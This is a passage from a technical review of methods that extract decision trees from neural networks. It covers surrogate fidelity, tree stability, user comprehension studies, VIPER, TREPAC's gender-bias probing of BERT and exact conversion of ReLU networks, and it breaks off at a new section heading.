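Craven found that a surrogate can predict better than a similar model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the opposite with linear models. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. He measured fidelity and accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92.

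| Model | R² on actual insurance costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh argues that the surrogate failed to capture the part of the network's behaviour that gave the network its advantage. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. The surrogate must also have copied some of the network's errors.

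The difference from Craven's results makes sense because extra examples labeled by the network help most in the lower parts of a tree, where few training examples remain. A linear model with a few coefficients uses all the data to estimate each one, so extra examples help it much less.

Eshbaugh also tested a surrogate on inputs outside the network's training range. He trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Fidelity was about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes. But the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network for middle incomes, with a typical error about 38% larger, and more accurately for high incomes, with a typical error about 9% smaller. For low incomes, fidelity fell to 0.29.

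A hospital that starts treating a different group of patients could face both problems. It can measure fidelity on the new patients immediately, but it has to wait for correct diagnoses to find out whether the network or the tree is more accurate for them.

Fidelity may also be harder to achieve with larger networks than with the ones Craven used. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested this with LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. As the networks became more complex, fidelity fell most steeply for linear surrogates and also fell sharply for ordinary decision trees. Trees with gradual tests, which can send an input partly down both branches, stayed much more faithful. The paper proposed this method itself, so independent tests would be useful. The result still suggests that TREPAN may lose fidelity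 on complex networks, because its tests are abrupt and its tree has to describe the whole network instead of a small region.

### Whether another run gives the same tree

TREPAN draws its inputs at random, so two runs on the same network can produce different trees. If two tests are almost equally good, chance differences between the samples can decide which one goes at a node, and every test below that node may then change. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016) treats stability as a separate requirement from fidelity, and measures it by extracting several trees from one random forest and comparing their structures.

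Repeated extractions from the same model can produce very different trees. *Approximation Trees* (2018) extracted a tree from the same random forest 100 times. With an ordinary method, almost every six-layer tree had a unique structure. The paper's own method, which draws more inputs until the best test can be identified with confidence, produced a few structures that kept recurring. But even with 95% confidence in each choice, the chance of making every choice the same way in a tree with 31 tests, Craven's limit, is only 0.95^31, or about 20%.

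Smaller trees can be much more stable. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports 100 extractions on breast-cancer data, using trees with at most three levels of tests.

| | Most common tree | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Without stabilization | 11% of runs | 5% |
| With stabilization | 94% of runs | 5% |

The stabilized method started with 1,000 inputs and could draw up to 100,000. The features in these trees help explain the instability, because they include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are closely related. Trees that test different ones could classify nearly all patients the same way.

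Unstable trees can therefore all have high fidelity, but a doctor who reads only one might conclude that the network relies on the radius and ignores the perimeter. The averages in Craven's tables do not show this problem, because they cover the trees' size and fidelity but not which features the trees test. One precaution is to run TREPAN several times on the same network and rely only on tests that keep appearing.

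### Whether people understand the trees

Craven used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test his trees on readers. Confalonieri and colleagues did so with TREPAN and a modified version called Trepan Reloaded. The modified version prefers tests on general concepts, which they expected people to find more familiar. It takes these concepts from an ontology, a formal description of a field that arranges its concepts from general to specific. If a feature's concept covers k of the ontology's N concepts, including itself, the information gain of a test on that feature becomes

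adjusted gain = gain × log k / log N

In a small loan example, "loan applicant" covers 2 of 13 concepts, so a test on it keeps 27% of its gain. Features missing from the ontology get an adjusted gain of zero.

The researchers recruited 63 participants from students, friends and acquaintances. Each participant saw trees about either loans or heart disease. They used the trees to classify cases, judged statements about, for example, whether education affects a loan decision, and looked for a change that would reverse an unfavourable decision.

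| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Average time, TREPAN | Average time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a change that reverses the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

In the first two tasks, people made more mistakes and took longer with more complex trees, which supports Craven's use of size. But the modified trees were easier to use even after the researchers accounted for complexity. Two trees of the same size can therefore be easier or harder to understand depending on which features they test.

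Of the 63 participants, 28 had doctorates and 47 were already familiar with decision trees, but they found a way to reverse the decision only about half the time with TREPAN's trees. Loan applicants without that background might do worse on this task, which is the one most likely to matter to them.

The modified trees agreed with the networks almost as often as the original trees did, with fidelity falling from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease and from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans. However, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not test either, and its small loan tree tested gender first. This is a clear case of Rudin's problem, because a participant could read such a tree correctly and conclude that education has no effect, even if the network uses it. The study measured how well people understood the trees, but not whether they formed correct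 beliefs about the networks.

Other studies generally favour trees over alternative kinds of explanation. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), participants found trees easier to interpret than linear models as explanations of image classifiers. Confalonieri and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with a background in machine learning answered questions at least as accurately with trees as with lists of rules, although the trees were much larger.

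The best format for an explanation may depend on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees with written explanations of how a computer-controlled agent behaves. Participants answered slightly more than one extra question correctly on average when predicting the agent's actions with trees, but they preferred the text. However, those with little computer science experience predicted the actions better with one version of the text than with trees.

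Asking people whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. In a pilot study for *LIMEtree* (2020), a method that explains individual predictions with small trees, every participant rated the standard LIME explanations as easy or very easy to use. But the participants performed worse with the LIME explanations than with the trees, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

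## Later methods for fitting a tree to a network

Like TREPAN, later methods use the network to label inputs and then fit a tree to those labels. They differ in where the inputs come from, what tests a node can use, and what they guarantee about the tree.

### Changes to one part of TREPAN

Several researchers replaced the m-of-n tests, which Li, Song and colleagues (2022) say make TREPAN harder to apply to problems with many features. ExTree (Dancey, McLean and Bandar, 2004) keeps TREPAN's sampling but fits the tree with CART, a standard learner that tests one feature at a time. DecText (Boz, 2002) builds trees like those of C4.5. It divides continuous features into ranges in its own way and offers four ways of choosing tests, all meant to raise fidelity. Single-feature tests are easier to read, but Craven's comparison suggests that a tree usually needs more of them to reach the same fidelity.

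Other methods choose the queries differently. Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999) generated inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. Their method then removes outliers and passes the remaining inputs to any tree learner. ANN-DT (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) queries the network at points interpolated from the training data. It can also handle networks with numerical outputs, which TREPAN cannot.

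*X-TREPAN* claims to extend TREPAN to numerical prediction, but its experiments don't show this clearly. Its body-fat tree sorts people into four classes, from "toned" to "obese", instead of predicting a percentage. It classified 61 of 63 people correctly, while a version of TREPAN with single-feature tests classified 58 correctly. On university admissions, the difference was two applicants out of 1,602. The paper reports accuracy, not fidelity, so these results don't show how well the trees describe the networks.

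X-TREPAN also handles generalized feedforward networks, whose connections can skip layers. TREPAN's procedure already covered these networks, because it does not depend on how a network is connected. X-TREPAN changed the file format that the program uses to read a network.

Fuzzy TREPAN, by Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec (1999), combines TREPAN with fuzzy decision trees, in which an input can go partly down several branches. The tree therefore handles patients with cholesterol levels of 199 and 201 almost identically, even if a test splits at 200. Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary tree cannot recover from following the wrong branch, whereas in a fuzzy tree the other branches still contribute to the answer. However, a reader may have to combine several leaves to explain one classification.

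### Sampling from groups of similar inputs

TREPAN's default sampler draws each feature separately, which in medical data can produce impossible patients. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) treats the training data as a mixture of groups, each with its own mean and standard deviation for every feature. To create an input, the method picks a group at random and draws every feature from that group's normal distributions. The features are independent within a group but can depend on each other overall because the groups differ.

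At a lower node, the method changes how often it picks each group. If the path to the node limits feature i to the range from s_i to t_i, group j gets a weight proportional to

φ_j · Π_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)]

Here φ_j is the group's share of all inputs, μ_ji and σ_ji are the group's mean and standard deviation for feature i, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The product is the share of the group that would reach the node.

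Suppose half the patients belong to a group with a mean age of 30 and half to one with a mean age of 70, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. The older group also has higher blood pressure. At a node that requires an age above 50, 97.7% of the older group qualify but 2.3% of the younger group do. The method therefore draws 97.7% of its patients at that node from the older group, with that group's blood pressure. TREPAN would draw blood pressure from both groups equally unless its statistical tests led it to build a local model.

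Every test compares one feature with a threshold, so a path only restricts each feature to a range. This lets the method sample exactly from its model of the inputs at a node, without the bias that m-of-n tests cause in TREPAN's DrawInstance procedure.

The method also chooses which leaf to expand differently. It measures the impurity of a leaf as

reach × (1 − Σ_y p_y²)

where p_y is the share of the leaf's inputs to which the model gives class y. It then expands the leaf whose best test would reduce this impurity most. TREPAN, by contrast, scores a leaf before looking for a test.

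#### A guarantee about the greedy tree

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree the same procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that each node has a single best test. It does not give the number of samples needed.

This guarantees stability but not fidelity. If the tree built from unlimited data agrees with the model on 80% of inputs, more samples bring the extracted tree closer to that tree, so its agreement with the model approaches 80%. In repeated extractions from a diabetes model, two trees had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes with 2,000 samples and at 67% with 20,000. Born-again trees, an earlier method, reached 22% and 25% at the same sample sizes because they use rejection sampling, which yields few new inputs at the lower nodes.

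#### Fidelity and a medical example

Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the tree's "yes" answers match the model's, and how many of the model's "yes" answers the tree reproduces. A tree that always answers "no" scores 0, however rare the disease is. For three neural networks, the results were:

| Data | New method | CART |
|---|---|---|
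| Breast cancer | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin diseases | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The method also beat CART on the other test problems, but the paper does not compare it with TREPAN, which already sampled separately at each node.

The most useful result came from the diabetes model, a random forest with 384 features and an F1 score of only 0.24 on real diagnoses. The extracted tree showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a low risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice that lowered their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no earlier visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might have stopped preventive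 care for patients who still needed it.

A ranking of the forest's most influential features would not have revealed the problem. The effect occurred only in this group, so none of the features in that part of the tree was in the top 40.

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a machine-learning background to answer questions using either the tree or a list of rules. On one question, about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. The researchers checked four of the five diabetes questions against the forest. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the list's answers matched on three. Confalonieri and colleagues' study of TREPAN did not include this check.

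### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed both the tests and the way of fitting them. Each internal node i computes a weighted sum of all the features and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p_i(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(w_i·x + b_i)))

The weights w_i and bias b_i are learned, and a larger β makes the choice more abrupt. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

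The user chooses the depth of the tree in advance. Training then adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. TREPAN, by contrast, never revises a test once it has chosen it. The error for one input is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Q_ℓk is that leaf's probability for class k, and T_k is the target probability. The paper's printed formula takes a further logarithm of the sum. This must be a misprint, because the sum is never positive.

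In these experiments, Frosst and Hinton got more information from each training example, without generating new inputs, by mixing its correct label with the network's probabilities. For an untidy handwritten 3, the network might give 70% to "3" and 25% to "8", so the tree can also learn from how similar the two digits are.

Early in training, some nodes sent almost every input down the same branch and stopped improving. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches, and halved its strength at each successive level of the tree because uneven splits are often appropriate at deeper nodes.

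| Data | Depth | Tree trained on labels only | Tree trained with the network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Printed letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |

Help from the network closed about half of the accuracy gap for digits but only a sixth of it for letters. The paper doesn't report fidelity, but its range can be calculated from the accuracy figures. On digits, the tree and the network must both have been right on at least 95.97% of the test images, and they must have disagreed on at least 2.45%. Fidelity was therefore between about 96.0% and 97.6%. The same calculation for letters gives a range of 76.9% to 85.1%.

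#### Whether a soft tree is readable

Frosst and Hinton classify an input using only the leaf with the highest probability, so an explanation consists of the tests on one path. For digit images, the path has eight tests, but every test assigns a weight to each of the 784 pixels. The whole tree has 255 internal nodes and about 200,000 weights and biases.

When the inputs are images, people can view a node's weights as a picture. In a smaller tree, one node that separated 3s from 8s responded to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the top node separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Medical features such as age and cholesterol do not form a picture, so a doctor would have to read the weights as numbers.

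A soft tree can reproduce Craven's five-input unit perfectly with a single internal node that uses the unit's own weights and bias, but this tree would explain no more than the unit itself does. TREPAN's tree for the same unit has two nodes, with the rule written in words.

### VIPER: trees for control policies

A tree that replaces a controller can create new situations, as Craven's elevator tree would if it ran the cars. The tree would have had few training examples of those situations.

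VIPER, which *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced, addresses this by collecting inputs while the tree itself is in control. It works on a policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in every state of a system. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents acting at once, gives a clear account of it:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round, this policy is the network.
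2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from the collection, favouring states in which a mistake could be costly.
5. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, and use it as the policy in the next round.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The repeated collection of states comes from DAgger, a 2011 method for imitating an expert. VIPER adds the weighting in step 4. It uses the network's Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network. If V(s) is the value of following the network from the start, the weight of a state is

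V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Suppose an elevator network estimates a value of −10 for stopping at a floor and −10.1 for continuing. VIPER gives this state a weight of 0.1, the difference between the two values, because the choice hardly matters. In another state the estimates are −10 and −40, so the weight is 30 and VIPER is 300 times as likely to draw that state. The tree can then use its few nodes on decisions that matter. The weighting also reduces the influence of near-ties, which made Craven's elevator tree look less faithful than it was in practice.

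With two actions, the weight is exactly how much worse the wrong action is, by the network's estimates. With more actions, the weight can be misleading because it reflects the worst action, even if the tree is more likely to confuse two good ones.

When a network outputs only the probability of each action and has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead. These indicate how likely the network is to choose each action, but do not directly measure how much a mistake would reduce future reward.

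DAgger's theoretical guarantee does not apply to VIPER, because the guarantee requires a learner whose errors stay limited as new data arrive, and no such learner is known for decision trees. VIPER refits the tree to all the data in each round. But a finished tree is easier to verify than a network. In one experiment, VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses at a simple version of Pong.

Later papers criticize the size of VIPER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found them much smaller than DAgger's but still larger than their performance required. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through a deep tree, even though a computer can always list the tests behind an action. It also notes that VIPER handles only discrete actions, such as "stop" and "continue",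 not continuous ones, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

### TREPAC: sample sizes with a guarantee

TREPAC is closer to TREPAN, but it chooses the number of queries using PAC theory. Ozaki and colleagues allow the tree to disagree with the model on up to k of the sampled inputs. If ε is the largest acceptable share of disagreements, δ the acceptable risk of failure and H the set of possible trees, the required number of inputs m is at least k/ε and at least

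(1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

According to their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree within this limit has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε.

TREPAC draws the whole sample at the start and grows a tree with single-feature tests. It stops when the tree disagrees with the model on at most k inputs, reaches its size limit, or has no nodes left to expand. A tree that reaches the size limit with more than k disagreements does not get this guarantee.

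#### Gender bias in language models

Ozaki and colleagues applied TREPAC to four language models, two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, which can fill in a missing word in a sentence. They gave the models sentences of the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether each model preferred "she" or "he". They varied the birth period, place and occupation, using 22 on-off features.

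With ε at 20% and δ at 10%, they drew 124 to 546 sentences, depending on k and tree size. The table shows results for trees with up to ten internal nodes, from 409 queries with k set to 10.

| Model | Average fidelity over all possible sentences |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 99.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 97.3% |

Occupation mattered most. Half of the common rules in the trees linked "nurse" to "she", while others linked "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" to "he". For BERT-large, the 409 queries took about 21 minutes, and fitting the tree took less than a thousandth of a second.

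Fidelity was well above the guaranteed 80%, but the guarantee was not really necessary, because five periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 possible sentences. Sentences could repeat within a sample, and six of the 16 sample sizes were larger than 360. The researchers could query every sentence and measure fidelity exactly, which is how they obtained the figures in the table.

The models date from 2018 and 2019 and have roughly 110 to 355 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models. A larger model would make each query slower but would not change the method. The features are the main limitation, because the trees describe only how the models complete one sentence pattern. To extract a tree from any language model this way, someone first has to choose a small set of features and a way to turn them into sentences.

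#### How far the guarantee goes

The PAC guarantee applies only to inputs from the distribution that produced the sample. As Craven noted, a tree fitted using TREPAN's artificial inputs therefore has no such guarantee for real patients, but a large set of unlabelled patient records would allow one.

TREPAC never draws new inputs at lower nodes, so its tests there can rest on very few inputs, the weakness TREPAN was designed to fix. Ozaki and colleagues would like to add TREPAN's node-by-node sampling, but this would change the input distribution, and the theory would have to account for that.

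The published proof also has a gap. It replaces m with its smallest allowed value in a term that grows with m, so the formula can give too small a sample. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution, using the paper's count of possible trees, confirms the sample sizes in the experiment. But the formula requires only 2,818 inputs when ε is 1%, k is 1, δ is 10%, and there are 3^22 possible trees, the paper's count for trees with three internal nodes. For that sample size, the direct calculation gives an upper limit of 46% on the risk of failure.

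Craven thought agnostic PAC learning suited extraction better because, unlike TREPAC's theory, it does not assume that some tree in H matches the model exactly. The goal is a tree whose fidelity is within ε of the best that any tree in H can achieve. This fits a user who wants the most faithful tree with, say, five nodes.

Craven found one algorithm with such a guarantee, T2, which Auer and others published in 1995. It finds the best tree with two levels of single-feature tests. Two levels are often too few, and T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 data sets. Versions for deeper trees exist, but their running time grows exponentially with depth.

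He also considered a result by Kearns and Mansour (1996), which TREPAC later used to estimate how large its trees needed to be. It shows that standard tree learners can reach any accuracy if some available test predicts slightly better than chance however the inputs are distributed. But the trees may become very large, so the result does not help much when people have to read them.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) uses the network's internal activations to extract a tree. It assumes that weighted sums of these activations indicate which tests an input has passed on its way down a suitable tree. Under that assumption, its algorithm extracts the tree in polynomial time, faster than any known algorithm that learns trees from examples or queries alone. The method is less general than TREPAN because it needs access to the activations and a network that represents the tree in this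 way.

For most users, it is simpler to test the finished tree on fresh inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number required:

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 5%, the required sample is 738 inputs. The fidelity measured on them will be within 5 percentage points of the true figure with at least 95% probability. This guarantee applies to a tree built by any method and does not assume that a perfect tree exists. The inputs must still come from the distribution the user cares about.

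### Choosing a method

For tables of features such as patient records, the main choice is between TREPAN, which uses compact m-of-n tests, and Bastani and colleagues' method, which uses simpler tests and more realistic sampling. Soft trees suit images because people can look at the weights. VIPER is the natural choice if the tree will control something. TREPAC suits cases where the user can sample from the right distribution and a small tree is likely to fit.

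| Method | Source of queries | Test at a node | Guarantee | Internal nodes in published examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | training examples and new inputs at each node | m-of-n | none for the whole tree | about 4 to 26 |
| Bastani and colleagues | new inputs at each node, from a mixture of groups | one feature | approaches the greedy tree, not the model | 7 and 15 in the user study |
| Soft decision tree | training examples | weighted sum of all features | none | 255 for digits, with 8 on each path |
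| VIPER | states that the network and the trees reach | one feature | none from the extraction itself | no fixed limit, can be too deep to follow |
| TREPAC | one sample at the start | one feature | minimum fidelity on the sampled distribution, if at most k disagreements remain | 3 to 18 |

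## Exact conversion of a network into a tree

For some networks, one can use the weights to build a tree that gives exactly the same output as the network for every input. Aytekin (2022) stated this claim without qualification in the title *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. It is true of feedforward networks built from rectified linear units, the most common hidden units in modern networks. But the resulting trees look very different from TREPAN's and are usually much harder to read.

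### How units become tests

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has the transfer function max(0, z), where z is its net input. The unit is off and outputs 0 when z is zero or less. Otherwise, it is on and outputs z. Once we know which hidden units are on, the rest of the computation only multiplies by constants and adds, so the network's output is a linear function of its inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden ReLUs with these net inputs:

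- z1 = x1 − 1
- z2 = x2 − 1
- z3 = x1 + x2 − 4

Let the output be y = h1 + h2 − 2h3 − 1, where h1, h2 and h3 are the units' activations. When all three units are on, y = (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) − 2(x1 + x2 − 4) − 1 = 5 − x1 − x2. When only the third unit is off, h3 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 − 3.

The tree tests the units one after another. Each path is a pattern of on and off states, and each leaf holds the formula for that pattern:

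- x1 ≤ 1 (unit 1 off):
  - x2 ≤ 1 (unit 2 off): y = −1
  - x2 > 1 (unit 2 on):
    - x1 + x2 ≤ 4 (unit 3 off): y = x2 − 2
    - x1 + x2 > 4 (unit 3 on): y = 6 − 2x1 − x2
- x1 > 1 (unit 1 on):
  - x2 ≤ 1 (unit 2 off):
    - x1 + x2 ≤ 4 (unit 3 off): y = x1 − 2
    - x1 + x2 > 4 (unit 3 on): y = 6 − x1 − 2x2
  - x2 > 1 (unit 2 on):
    - x1 + x2 ≤ 4 (unit 3 off): y = x1 + x2 − 3
    - x1 + x2 > 4 (unit 3 on): y = 5 − x1 − x2

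For the input x1 = 2.5, x2 = 2, the activations are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the network's output is 1.5 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The last leaf also gives 5 − 4.5 = 0.5.

Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but the tree has only seven leaves because unit 3 cannot be the only unit on. That would require two inputs of at most 1 to add up to more than 4. If the network is a classifier that outputs "on" when y exceeds 0, six of the leaves need a further test of their formula, which brings the complete classification tree to 12 internal nodes.

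In a deeper network, the test for a unit depends on the path. Suppose a unit in a second hidden layer has the net input h1 + h2 − 2. Where units 1 and 2 are both on, its test is x1 + x2 > 4. Where only unit 1 is on, the test is x1 > 3, and where both are off, the unit is always off. For a network with two hidden layers, the general formula is

y = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x

Here x is the list of inputs with a constant 1 added for the biases, and the W's are the weight matrices. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in its layer that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The rows of W₂D₁W₁ are the tests for the second layer, so each on/off pattern in the first layer produces its own set of tests.

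*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) had already published a conversion algorithm for ReLU classifiers, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) later proved that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. Most tests in these trees compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and Li and colleagues call such tests oblique. Two of the three units in the example use only one input, but a trained unit normally gives some weight to every input.

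### How many leaves the tree needs

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a straight line. With more inputs, it divides the input space along a flat surface. One layer of n units on d inputs can create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. For three units and two inputs, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the example.

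| Hidden units | Inputs | On/off patterns | Largest number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 64 | 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,081 |
| 40 | 13 | 1.1 trillion | about 21 billion |

Aytekin warned that a first layer of 64 units alone would produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches, which is intractable, but added that many might be redundant. With only two inputs, nearly all of them are redundant, because the number of regions grows polynomially with the number of units when the number of inputs is fixed. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) likewise proved, in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, that their trees grow polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. Their algorithm tracks which inputs can reach each node and adds a test for a unit only if both of its states are possible there.

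This doesn't help much with 13 inputs, as in the heart-disease data. The 303 patients can fall into at most 303 of the 21 billion possible regions, so almost all the leaves of such a tree would match no patient in the data.

### Building only the visited branches

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that builds only the branches that a given data set uses. It runs the data through the network, records the patterns that occur, and adds nodes for them.

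Monke and colleagues estimated from smaller experiments that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert a network with 10,000 hidden units, while Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

However, the smaller tree is exact only for patterns that occurred in the data. If a new patient's data produces a pattern that has no branch, the tree produces no output. Adding the missing branch requires the original network, so the hospital must keep it. Removing only the impossible branches would keep the tree exact for every input, but would take much more time and memory.

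A missing branch can also serve as a warning that the network is combining its units in a way it never did on the training data. RENTT records how many examples reach each node, so developers can see which regions have too little data.

### Proofs and faster computation

Exact trees are useful for proving how a network will behave, because a proof about the tree also holds for the network if the tree covers every possible input. The network can then stay in use. VIPER's proof about Pong applies only to the extracted tree, so the tree has to play the game in place of the network.

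Chang and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems. Using the tree made verification up to 21 times faster for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and up to twice as fast for CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. A smaller speedup for CartPole is what one would expect from the region count, since it has four inputs and MountainCar has two, but two problems are too few to establish a trend.

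A tree can also save computation, because each input needs only the tests on one path. Aytekin compared two tiny networks, each with four hidden units, with their equivalent trees. One network approximated y = x², and the other separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. The operation counts for the trees are averages, because the paths in a tree differ in length.

| | Stored numbers | Comparisons | Multiplications and additions |
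|---|---|---|---|
| y = x², network | 13 | 4 | 16 |
| y = x², tree | 14 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Crescents, network | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Crescents, tree | 39 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

These savings depend on having few inputs, because every test in the tree uses all of them. The tree for the crescents also needs more than twice as much storage, and the extra storage grows with the number of regions.

### An equivalent tree may explain very little

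Aytekin's network for y = x² shows an exact tree at its most readable. With a single input, every test is a simple threshold. Aytekin removed the impossible branches, which reduced the tree from 16 leaves to five:

| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

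Aytekin pointed out that the ranges are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. The formulas also show that it gives negative outputs for x between about −0.12 and 0.21, although no square is negative. At x = 10, far outside the training range, it gives about 32 instead of 100.

Nguyen and colleagues converted networks with ten hidden units into exact trees for 20 tasks and compared them with C5 trees fitted to the networks' outputs. C5, the successor to C4.5, tests one feature at a time. All the exact trees had 100% fidelity. The table gives averages for four of the tasks, where each path to a leaf counts as a rule.

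| Task | C5: fidelity | C5: rules | C5: conditions per rule | Exact tree: rules | Exact tree: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Breast cancer | 96.5% | 8.9 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 11 |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 10 |
| Simulated sheepdog | 94.2% | 791.3 | 5.0 | 232.0 | 9 |

For room occupancy, the exact tree adds only 0.05 percentage points of fidelity, with five times as many rules. For the sheepdog controller, the exact tree has fewer rules than the C5 tree, because C5's single-feature tests need many small steps to follow a slanted boundary. But the exact trees are more complex than their rule counts suggest. The breast-cancer data have 30 features, so one rule with 11 weighted sums can contain 330 weights, which a doctor would find no easier to interpret than the network.

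Monke and colleagues call RENTT's trees "too complex to understand". They use the formula at a leaf to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output, and show users these contributions instead of the tree. In the three-unit example, an input of x1 = 2.5 and x2 = 2 reaches the leaf with the formula 5 − x1 − x2, so x1 contributes −2.5 and x2 contributes −2, added to a constant of 5.

These contributions are correct for that formula, but they can change abruptly between neighbouring regions. When x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.9, the formula is x1 + x2 − 3, and raising either input raises the output. If x1 stays at 2 and x2 is 2.1, the formula is 5 − x1 − x2, and raising either input lowers the output. The output is 0.9 in both cases. Someone who sees the formula for only one of these cases could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

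Monke and colleagues treat the contributions RENTT calculates as the ground truth. They report that the results of LIME and SHAP, another common method for dividing a prediction among the features, differ from these by more than 150% on realistic data. Part of the difference arises because SHAP measures contributions from the network's average output, while the leaf formula measures them from its own constant. Once the researchers corrected for this, SHAP agreed with RENTT for a network that had learned the absolute value of x. They acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings, and they have not tested their explanations on users.

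An equivalent tree only has to give the same outputs as the network, but an explanatory tree also has to be small enough to read and use tests that mean something to the reader. TREPAN gives up some fidelity to meet these requirements, which exact conversion cannot do. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims for exact trees built from symbols, and gives the example of a tree that sorts landscapes into categories such as swamp and savannah. Such a tree would be easy to follow, provided the symbols match what the network computes.

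#### Training a network to be a tree

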